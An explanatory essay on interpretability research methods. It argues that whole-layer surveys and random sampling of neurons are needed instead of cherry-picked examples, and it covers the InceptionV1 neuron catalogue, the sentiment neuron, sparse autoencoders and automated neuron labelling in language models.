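# Characterizing a whole layer instead of cherry-picking neurons in interpretability research

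## Why is a handful of well-chosen neurons weak evidence?

Much interpretability research deals with single neurons. A researcher finds a neuron in an image classifier that responds to curves, or to dog heads, publishes a picture of it, and draws conclusions about the whole network from a few such pictures. Readers usually cannot tell how many neurons the researcher looked at, or why the researcher chose these ones. This is selective reporting, even if the researcher acts in good faith. In a full survey, researchers instead examine every neuron in a layer and publish all of them, including the ones they could not make sense of. A well-known early example is a 2020 catalogue of the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier.

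### Neurons and features

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each made of neurons. Each neuron combines outputs of the previous layer into one number, its activation. In an image network, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is one detector that the network applies at every position of the image. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a text being in French. A single neuron or a combination of neurons may represent a feature.

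Researchers have two standard ways to guess what a neuron detects. They can run a large set of real inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most, known as its dataset examples. Or they can adjust an image step by step until it activates the neuron strongly, which produces a feature visualization. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on InceptionV1, argues that the two complement each other. Everything in a feature visualization is there because it raised the activation, so the image shows what causes the neuron to activate. Dataset examples show which ordinary images activate the neuron, and they can reveal a second, unrelated trigger.

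Neurons often respond to more than one thing. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues describe how one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

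Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can keep its features entirely separate and still have polysemantic neurons if the features lie along combinations of neurons rather than single ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the field's hypotheses. The usual tool for separating the features mixed in these neurons is a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features drawn from a large learned list.

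### Eight neurons out of 480

Suppose a layer has 480 neurons, of which 48 are clear, meaning that each responds to one thing a person can name. The other 432 are polysemantic or unreadable. If a paper has room to show eight neurons, its authors can pick all eight from the clear ones, and the figure will look the same as it would if all 480 were clear. Readers therefore can't tell from this what fraction of the layer is clear. The figure does establish that at least eight clear neurons exist, which is enough if the authors claim only that such neurons exist.

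A random draw of eight neurons from this layer would contain 0.8 clear ones on average, with a 43% chance of containing none. The chance that all eight would be clear is about six in a billion. If eight randomly drawn neurons were all clear, that would therefore be very strong evidence that the layer they came from had a larger share of clear neurons than this one.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit for the whole layer. If a share *p* of the neurons is clear, the chance that 20 random draws are all clear is roughly *p*²⁰. That is less than one in a thousand for *p* = 0.7 and reaches 5% at about *p* = 0.86. So if 20 neurons drawn at random all turn out clear, the share of clear neurons in the layer is at least about 86%, at 95% confidence. When every sampled neuron is clear, dividing three by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the share of unclear neurons, which is 15%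 for 20 neurons and 5% for 60. The limit hardly depends on the size of the layer, so 20 draws give about the same one for 10,000 neurons as for 480.

In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, Räuker and colleagues (2022) called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They argued that it makes methods look better than they are and may pull the field toward methods that can only explain the simple parts of a network. They asked researchers to also explain randomly or adversarially sampled neurons, and to state explicitly when a method succeeds only in limited cases.

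### Three remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to survey every neuron, which gives an exact count and catches rare neurons. If five of the 480 do something unusual, a random sample of 20 will miss all five about 81% of the time. But at ten minutes a neuron, surveying the layer takes 80 hours, and ten minutes is not long for a neuron that responds to three unrelated things. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. A team that has to cover the whole layer will be tempted to examine most neurons only briefly.

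Random sampling takes far less work than characterizing a whole layer, and it leaves time to examine each sampled neuron closely. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) inspected 128 random neurons from a 512-neuron layer of an image network trained to recognise scenes. They judged 69% to have learned some meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to be polysemantic. A sample of that size estimates these shares for the whole layer to within about seven percentage points. However, it doesn't provide a map of the layer, and someone who calls neurons clear too easily will still find plenty of clear ones in any sample.

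An even simpler convention is to show neurons in index order. Mu and Andreas print neurons 0 to 39 in their appendix and note that they did not cherry-pick them. They label 13 of the 40 (32.5%) as polysemantic, including a neuron for dining rooms, fire escapes and other things. That share is very near the figure from their random sample. Index numbers normally carry no meaning, so the first 40 neurons behave much like a random draw, and any reader can see that nobody skipped one. The convention can fail when a layer concatenates several branches, because the first 40 neurons may then all belong to one branch.

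The remaining option is to have a program score every unit. Mu and Andreas did this too, for all 512 neurons. Their method starts from images in which people have labeled every region with concepts from a set of 1,105, such as *water* or *bed*. For each neuron, the program keeps only the positions where the activation is in its top 0.5%. It then looks for the concept whose regions best overlap those positions, measuring overlap as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. The best single concept scored 0.059 on average. When the program could combine up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT, the average rose to 0.099.

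Those scores are low, and they show a drawback of automation. The search always returns the best label it can find, even if that label is poor. One neuron was labeled *bullring*, but longer formulas revealed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another responds to vertical rails, but the list has no concept for them, so the search labeled it *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape*. A program can label every neuron in a layer without showing how many labels are right, so Mu and Andreas checked a random sample by hand.

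It also helps to know what score a neuron would get by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) derives the distribution of chance scores mathematically and uses it to test the neurons of TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Some neurons' responses to single concepts were statistically significant but only moderately strong.

### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a well-known case in which a single neuron tracks whether a review is positive or negative. The researchers trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model read text one byte at a time and kept a running state of 4,096 units. To test what the state contained, the researchers trained a simple classifier on it to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One unit stood out among those the classifier relied on.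 The distribution of its values on IMDB film reviews had two separate peaks, one for each kind of review.

A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the IMDB reviews correctly, while a classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded from the small gap that this unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains. When they fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the model wrote reviews with the matching sentiment, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

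The conclusion about information does not follow from the two percentages. They show that the unit is nearly sufficient for the task. They leave open whether the other 4,095 units hold the same information a second time. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), tested exactly that. They took the released language model, deleted the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs, and trained the classifier again on what was left. They did this for four collections of reviews, with these accuracies in percent:

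| Reviews | All neurons | Sentiment neuron removed | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron never lowered accuracy by as much as 0.7 points, and raised it slightly on the Stanford data. On all four collections, the remaining neurons did better than the neuron alone. The neuron alone came closest to the full set of neurons on IMDB, the source of the original comparison, and fell about three points short on the other three collections.

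Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a classifier on each neuron separately. A few other neurons predicted sentiment about as well as the sentiment neuron, but many predicted it poorly. They also trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution.

This shows that much of the information lies outside the famous neuron. The neuron is still unusual, since it takes around a hundred ordinary neurons to match it. The steering result is also unaffected. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from a classifier that sits on top of the language model, not from the language model itself, so their test doesn't show how much the model depends on the neuron when it writes.

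Neither study shows that the sentiment neuron is typical of the other 4,095. The 2017 abstract mentions disentangled features but names only one. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a different language model, GPT-2 small, represents sentiment differently, along a single direction in its activations to which many neurons contribute. One of these neurons activates on negative words that follow a contraction of "not". The paper calls its neuron examples anecdotal.

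### Leavitt and Morcos on intuition

The sentiment neuron became a cautionary example in a broader criticism of interpretability research. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and single examples. A striking picture can make researchers feel they understand a network even if it doesn't represent the network accurately. Inspecting pictures by eye also invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and lets researchers see what they already expect.

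One critique of neuron pictures identifies three assumptions that usually go unchecked: that the picture represents how the neuron behaves, that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of what the network does, and that the neuron is representative of the network. Each can fail. The first fails if a neuron responds most strongly to images of random static, but an optimizer searching for its ideal input returns a plain grey square. The third is unsupported in the eight-neuron figure, which does not show that those eight neurons are representative of the network.

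Leavitt and Morcos's evidence against the assumption about responsibility comes mostly from work on class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response differs between the categories a classifier distinguishes. In an earlier study, they had trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks did about as well without it, and some did better, which Leavitt and Morcos take as a warning that selective neurons may be misleading. But a curve detector would score low on class selectivity, because curves occur in cups, snakes and wheels alike, so a network that can do without class-selective neurons may still need curve detectors. They also cite Donnelly and Roegiest's retrained classifier as if it had measured the network's own ability to detect sentiment, which is more than that experiment tested.

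Leavitt and Morcos's recommendations hold up better than this part of their evidence. They recommend that researchers state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, compare results with a baseline, quantify their methods, and say where an example lies in the distribution it comes from. They also recommend testing on people any method meant to help people understand a network. To show how a hypothesis can be made refutable, Leavitt and Morcos start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, which no result could contradict, and turn it into a prediction. If single neurons matter, switching off the neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and lower it more the more selective the neuron is. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, switching off the matching combination should lower accuracy more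 than switching off any single neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos list work by Olah and colleagues among claims that rest on visual or qualitative evidence. Olah and colleagues had defended qualitative research in an essay that March, noting that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. They had also offered seven lines of evidence for their curve detectors, including synthetic test images and a reimplementation with weights set by hand. But in the same essay they claim that neurons, or in some cases combinations of neurons, are typically understandable, and their examples are curve detectors, a family of texture-boundary detectors and a dog-head detector. Even thorough tests of these examples can't show what is typical, because that requires counting how many neurons are understandable.

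## What did the 2020 survey of InceptionV1 do, and what did it leave undone?

The catalogue of InceptionV1 neurons was part of Circuits, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. In the series, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI reported its attempt to reverse-engineer this one image classifier. The plan, as described in Distill, was to go through the model "neuron by neuron" and try to understand each one and its connections. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, and the catalogue covers the first 1,056. The team chose these partly because they are the easiest, since they are close to the input and there are not many of them.

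### Five layers, sorted into families

| Layer | Neurons | What the team found there |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Mostly detectors for edges and for color contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edge detectors that tolerate small shifts in position |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, absence of color |
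| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, spirals, fur, crude heads, and many neurons that are hard to describe |

The last two layers hold 70% of these neurons. Each of these two layers joins several branches that scan the image with filters of different sizes, as described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper that introduced the network.

The team judged each neuron by its feature visualization, its dataset examples, how the previous layer produces it, and how the next layer uses it. They sorted the neurons into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. Sorting the first layer was easy. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a reader's summary of the catalogue, 85% of the neurons in that layer fall into just two groups. The fifth layer has more than a dozen groups, many of them complex. The team released the full classification, with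 one data file per layer, so other researchers could check it or build on it.

The catalogue represents each neuron by its feature visualization. The team meant these pictures as names, like variable names in a computer program, because nobody can remember hundreds of index numbers. They did not intend a picture to capture everything its neuron does.

Clicking on a neuron's picture shows its 50 strongest connections to the previous layer and its 50 strongest to the next. That covers 50 of the 64 inputs to a neuron in conv2d1 but only 50 of the 256 inputs to one in mixed3b, so most of that neuron's inputs are not shown. Many of the weights shown for the mixed layers are also approximations, because the team multiplied two successive steps of the computation together and ignored the cut-off at zero between them.

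### Reading a neuron from its weights

The black-and-white detector in mixed3a is a simple example of how the team used these connections. A neuron in InceptionV1 multiplies the activations of earlier neurons by learned weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Almost all of this detector's large weights are negative, and they connect it to neurons that detect colors. Any color lowers the sum, so the neuron activates only where color is missing. The team summarized it as NOT (color 1 OR color 2 OR ...). The detector may help the classifier because black-and-white photographs are more common in some image categories than in others.

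This reading works only if the researcher already knows that the earlier neurons detect colors. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's slides for a 2020 computer vision conference, uses that dependence to argue for completeness. Reverse-engineering a network means understanding its weights, and understanding a weight requires understanding the neurons it connects. The first step is therefore to "analyze and understand every neuron". An unidentified neuron leaves a gap in the explanation of every later neuron it feeds.

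The team's study of curve detectors, which followed the catalogue, opens with the same ambition of reverse-engineering a whole network. The team thought this might be possible if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, but immediately added that they knew some neurons were not meaningful.

The catalogue grew out of Olah's wish to have spent at least a little time thinking about each neuron in InceptionV1, more than out of concern about selective reporting. The team mentions cherry-picking once, when offering the lists of 50 connections to readers who want an unbiased view of the weights. Others can draw the lesson that researchers should survey a layer before generalizing about it, but the team didn't state this as a rule.

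OpenAI built a website, the Microscope, that shows visualizations of every neuron in several vision models, so that others could check the team's claims. If a researcher says that one neuron detects cars and gets its input from a wheel detector and a window detector, anyone can look up all three. The published catalogue also has a place for what the team did not understand, although in the essay that opened the series, Olah and colleagues had promised only overviews of "all the features we understand to exist".

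The team called the families ad hoc groupings made by people, meant mainly to help researchers find their way around the network. They suspected that some families were real, but said that many others were conveniences or guesses they had little confidence in. Their model was Mendeleev, who is said to have arrived at the periodic table by sorting cards with the elements written on them. They left open whether the families reflect real clusters in the network or only suit human readers.

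### Fifteen neurons nobody was looking for

The best argument for surveying every neuron is a family in mixed3a that the team had not expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) reports finding it "when systematically characterizing the early layers" of the network. Its fifteen neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurry texture on the other, typically the mesh of a microphone in front of an out-of-focus background.

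To test the family, the researchers generated artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying both the angle and the difference between the patterns. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. The weights fit these results. All the detectors draw on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine texture and one for coarse, but differ in where they detect each. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to the family, eight help to detect boundaries. Schubert and colleagues also found similar detectors in three other networks, all roughly a third of the way through the layers.

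A random sample of twenty of the 256 neurons in mixed3a would include at least one of the fifteen detectors about 72% of the time, but only 1.2 of them on average. A single detector is puzzling, and Olah and colleagues say that these detectors confused them at first. The pattern is much easier to recognize when all fifteen are shown side by side, each turned to a different angle.

Researchers can also find this kind of neuron by searching for it, but unlike the survey team, they need to know what to look for. Entezari and Bair (2019) knew that some cells in the macaque visual cortex are selective for blur, so they looked for similar units in AlexNet, an older image classifier. They found units that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions.

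### People and programs as labelers

An automatic method for labeling every neuron already existed. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored each neuron's overlap with 1,197 single concepts and counted the neuron as a detector for the best match if the score exceeded 0.04. Mu and Andreas later applied the same score to combinations of concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the 0.04 threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that few neurons pass it even in the network that did best.

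The limits of a fixed list of labels, which Bau and colleagues acknowledge, matter most in early layers. An automatic report from MIT CSAIL labels only 13 of the 96 neurons in a first layer, five of them as *veined* and one as *sky*. The list includes colors and textures, but has no entry for an edge at a particular angle.

Olah's team ran into the same problem when they compared their families with labels from Network Dissection. Neurons in mixed3b that looked to them like curve or boundary detectors weakly matched other labels, often for whole objects that a layer so close to the input is unlikely to detect. Neuron 372, for example, matched *cat* best, but the team thought it was detecting whiskers pointing left.

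"Whiskers pointing left" is a more precise description, which a person could give because people are not limited to a fixed list. But the two labels are compatible, since an image with whiskers usually contains a cat. The team also judged its own label by eye. To show that it is better, someone would have to test how well each label predicts the neuron's activation on new images, including cats without visible whiskers.

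Bau and colleagues had checked their labels with outside raters, and in doing so they covered every neuron in five layers of AlexNet, three years before the InceptionV1 catalogue. Raters saw 15 images per neuron, with the most activating regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. Neurons counted as interpretable if the raters agreed with a description that a person had written for an earlier study. Within that group, a second set of raters judged the human descriptions again, and raters also judged the automatic labels:

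| AlexNet layer | Interpretable neurons | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Of the 1,376 neurons, 882 (64%) passed. The human descriptions beat the automatic ones in every layer, most clearly in the first, which supports the decision of Olah's team to sort early neurons by hand. The test also shows that, with moderate effort, the team could have asked people who had not written the descriptions to judge them. However, the AlexNet raters saw only the strongest activations, so a neuron could pass and still respond more weakly to something else.

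### Minutes for some neurons, months for others

The 2020 survey reported no blind ratings of its neuron families and no independent sorting by a second person, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree. The effort per neuron also varied widely, from whole articles about some neurons to a few minutes of investigation for many others.

The curve detectors show how much work is needed between those extremes. The team expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors in mixed3b but spent months. For one of them, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. The images that activated it most were reliably curves. But strong activations are rare, and most of the images he had labeled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at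 all, which the team attributed at least partly to labeling errors. When the team weighted images by how much they contributed to the neuron's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

So even for the best-studied neuron in the network, "curve detector" needs qualification. The team nevertheless argued that a glance is usually enough to understand a family's main function, and said that their first impression of the curve detectors had been right. But a neuron in the next layer, mixed4a, shows that a first impression can be wrong. It looks like a curve detector with some confusing extra responses, but its dataset examples show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

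Many neurons in mixed3b did not fit any family well. Some seem to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things, so they are too complex to describe simply but not specific enough to fit a more complex description. Olah estimated that the team had covered about 80% of early vision, which would leave roughly 210 of the 1,056 neurons unexplained. According to the slides, about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons in the whole network were understood "quite well".

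If both figures use the same standard, the team understood about 24% of the neurons after the fifth layer. Some of the remaining neurons may be clear to anyone who studies them. But the 80% comes from layers the team picked for being easy, so it can't be applied to the rest of the network.

### Does the catalogue answer the charge of cherry-picking?

Critics have objected that Olah and colleagues, in the opening essay of the Circuits work, picked a few neurons and circuits that make sense from a vast number and did not allow for how many others they could have tried. With enough candidates, some will look meaningful by luck.

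For neurons, the catalogue addresses much of the concern about cherry-picking. Two of the essay's three main examples, the curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors, come from the first five layers, where readers can see them among all their neighbors, including those the team could not explain. Luck is a poor explanation for a family of neurons that covers every direction and that the team could imitate with weights set by hand. The third example, a dog-head detector, is in a later layer that the catalogue does not cover.

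The survey does much less for circuits. A circuit could involve any of 122,880 pairs of neurons between mixed3a and mixed3b alone, and the catalogue explains a small selection of circuits that the team found interesting. The lists of 50 connections let a skeptical reader inspect others, but they don't show how many of those would be as easy to read as the black-and-white detector. Olah and colleagues concede that even the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

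The slides raise a similar worry about how the team can know it isn't fooling itself. Olah answers with experiments. When the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. The team also rebuilt hundreds of neurons across five layers, using a short program to fill in the weights, and the resulting curve detectors worked. These experiments are strong tests of particular circuits, but they can't show how common such circuits are.

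### Curve detectors that no neuron revealed

A list of all the neurons in a layer may still miss some of its features, because a feature can be spread over several neurons. Bau and colleagues had found good reason to start with single neurons. When they replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random combinations of them, which preserved all the information, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Neurons are therefore much better units than random combinations, though other combinations may be better still.

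Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations in the same five layers. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders with two to eight times as many features as input neurons, then tested the curve features with artificial curves of many angles and radii, as Olah's team had done with neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles those detectors did not cover.

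The team had noticed those gaps and thought "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, helped fill them. Gorton's autoencoder broke one of these neurons down mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double one. Gorton suspected the leftover came from a flaw in the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. In these, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew. This fits the idea that the neuron carries two separate features, although the penalty also influences which features an autoencoder learns.

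Some neurons that had not fit the catalogue also became easier to describe. One in conv2d1, which the team could not place in any family, split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrast and edges. In mixed3b, a boundary detector that responded more strongly to fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

These results come from a much less complete survey than the one they correct. In the two mixed layers, Gorton trained the autoencoders on only one branch each. The paper illustrates each of the five layers with a single interpretable feature, which Gorton believed was representative but did not systematically show to be. These examples establish that the neuron catalogue missed real curve features, but readers cannot tell from them how many of the other learned features are equally clear. *Uncovering Branch specialization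 in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the approach to later layers, again through examples.

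## Did researchers keep the standard when they moved to language models?

The InceptionV1 catalogue covers 1,056 neurons. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is small by today's standards, has 307,200, about 290 times as many. At ten minutes a neuron, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to examine them all. Even at a minute and a half each, it would take almost four years.

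Neurons in language models also tend to be harder to interpret. These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them in two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons, work on each token separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Softmax Linear Units* that polysemantic neurons seem to be an especially severe problem in transformers. Their team at Anthropic, which included Chris Olah, had worked hard to understand the first MLP layer of several models, but understood very little of it.

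Researchers therefore looked for substitutes. Elhage and colleagues rated random samples of neurons by hand, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues did the same with features from a sparse autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues still inspected every unit by hand, but their units were attention heads, and their model has only 144. Attention heads are the parallel components of an attention layer.

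| Study | Population | Units judged | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Neurons of 11 models | 660, drawn at random (60 per model) | Three of the authors |
| Bricken and colleagues | 512 neurons and 4,096 learned features of one layer | 162, drawn at random | One author |
| Bills and colleagues | 307,200 neurons | All | GPT-4 |
| Kissane and colleagues | 144 attention heads | All | One author |

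### Sixty neurons per model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether changing the network would make its neurons easier to understand. They replaced the function that computes each neuron's output with one they called SoLU, in which strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. Four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 produce outputs of about 2, 0, 2 and 0. If all four inputs are 1, each output is a quarter. A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, which favors representing it in a single neuron.

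The researchers trained ordinary and SoLU models in five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. For each sampled neuron, a rater saw about 20 text passages in which it was strongly active. The rater had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. Raters saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from.

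In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. That comparison used 60 neurons of each kind, too few to show whether SoLU had stopped working at that size: the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −9 to +26 percentage points. The gain in the smaller models is much more certain because it rests on 240 neurons of each kind.

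The raters disagreed about what counts as clear, and a larger sample would not have settled that. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

The SoLU models contained an extra normalization step, without which they performed much worse. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that this step let the network keep some features in weak activations and scale them back up afterwards. If so, SoLU moved part of the confusion into weak activations, which the raters did not examine. The team later added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because the strongest examples only show whether a neuron is clear when it is strongly active.

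The paper also describes what neurons do in different layers of a language model. Early neurons often join tokens into words, middle ones represent more abstract ideas, and late ones turn words back into tokens. One middle neuron, for example, activates on numbers only when they count people. Elhage and colleagues describe this part as informal and based on selected examples. Their random sample of 60 neurons could not have replaced it, because the model has 64 layers and the sample averages less than one neuron per layer.

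### Cherry-picked features, then a random sample

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, fewer than half as many as the InceptionV1 catalogue covers. They could have surveyed the layer by hand, but they thought neurons were the wrong units. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, one of which turned the 512 neurons into 4,096 features, while the largest produced 131,072. The move to learned features therefore made full surveys even less practical. Learned features dominated the field until some researchers returned to neurons in 2026.

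The paper examines four features closely, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, and says that the team cherry-picked them. A program can easily recognize Arabic letters, so the team could check the Arabic feature on millions of tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 25% at the feature's weakest activations and 98% at its strongest.

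To find out how clear the other features are, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples for each feature or neuron came from 11 equal steps between zero and its maximum activation, so weak activations counted too. Jermyn formed a hypothesis about what it detects, then gave a total of up to 14 points for his confidence in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fit both the activating tokens and the effect on the model's output.

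The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median for the features, scored separately at different activation levels, was 12. The sample size cannot explain a gap that large. But only one person did the rating, and Elhage and colleagues' three raters had shown how much people's standards can differ.

Before sampling, Bricken and colleagues left out 11% of the autoencoder's features: 168 that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. They say that almost none of the very rare features make sense, and believe that these are artifacts of training. Leaving out both groups is defensible, and the team disclosed it, but the median of 12 applies only to the remaining 89%.

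The 4,096 features also don't capture everything the layer does, so understanding all of them would not fully explain it. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides.

This study kept the 2020 standard in one respect. The team published every feature online, with its examples and effects on the output, and readers can put the features in random order to draw their own sample. But nobody grouped all 4,096 into families and noted which ones remained unexplained, as Olah's team had done for InceptionV1.

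### GPT-4 labels 307,200 neurons

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the InceptionV1 catalogue, came up with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and Bills and colleagues built a procedure from it. They gave GPT-4 a few passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and it wrote a short explanation. A model given only this explanation then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The explanation's score is based on how closely the predictions follow the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

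Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the project that the vast majority scored poorly, that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The team released all the explanations with their scores, so anyone can see how rare the good ones are.

One in 300 is not an estimate of how many neurons are clear, because a low score can mean that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern, or that the simulation went wrong. Bills and colleagues found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well.

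High scores are not fully reliable either. The test passages combined random ones with those that activate the neuron most. Bricken and colleagues point out that, for a rarely active unit, this mix mostly tests whether the explanation distinguishes strong activation from none. Their own automated test used examples from the whole range of activations, and features still did better than neurons.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested some of the best-scoring explanations more strictly. It checked whether each neuron activates on all texts about the concept in its explanation and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles that concept. Even these explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

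Labeling has become much cheaper since then. The research group EleutherAI estimated that it could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. But larger models have more units to label, and models such as Llama 3.1 70B could easily require hundreds of millions of labels, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

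A stricter check of a complete set of labels would be to replace a layer's activations with activations predicted from its labels and see how well the model still works. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this would cost at least $12,500 for 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token text.

### Random networks get good scores too

Accurate labels for most of a model's features do not by themselves show that researchers have found what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by applying the same method to networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on each model and on versions of it with random weights.

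They drew 100 random features from each autoencoder and had a language model write a label for each. To score a label, they gave it to a language model along with passages in which some tokens were marked, and asked whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word had a different input every time. The scores in this control fell almost to chance.

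This makes sense because a random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that is active only on the word "file", which is very easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

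Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many single-word features in the shuffled model but could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training had added structure. The two results are compatible, since Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in small models.

The features of trained models may still be meaningful, but a high average score shows only that the labels fit the activations, which can happen without any learning. Labeling every unit doesn't solve this, because a complete set of labels for a random network could look just as good. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report a randomized network's score next to the trained network's score. The difference between the two is more informative than either score alone.

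### All 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues' survey of GPT-2 small is the study closest to the 2020 catalogue. An earlier version cites the catalogue as the example it follows and briefly describes every attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which is few enough for one person to go through.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the 12 heads in each layer. Each learned feature has 12 parts, one for each head, and the size of a part indicates how much that head contributes. For every head, Robert Krzyzanowski looked at the ten features with the largest share from that head. These features were mostly about single words and word pairs in the first layers, more abstract in the middle layers, and mainly about grammar in the last layer.

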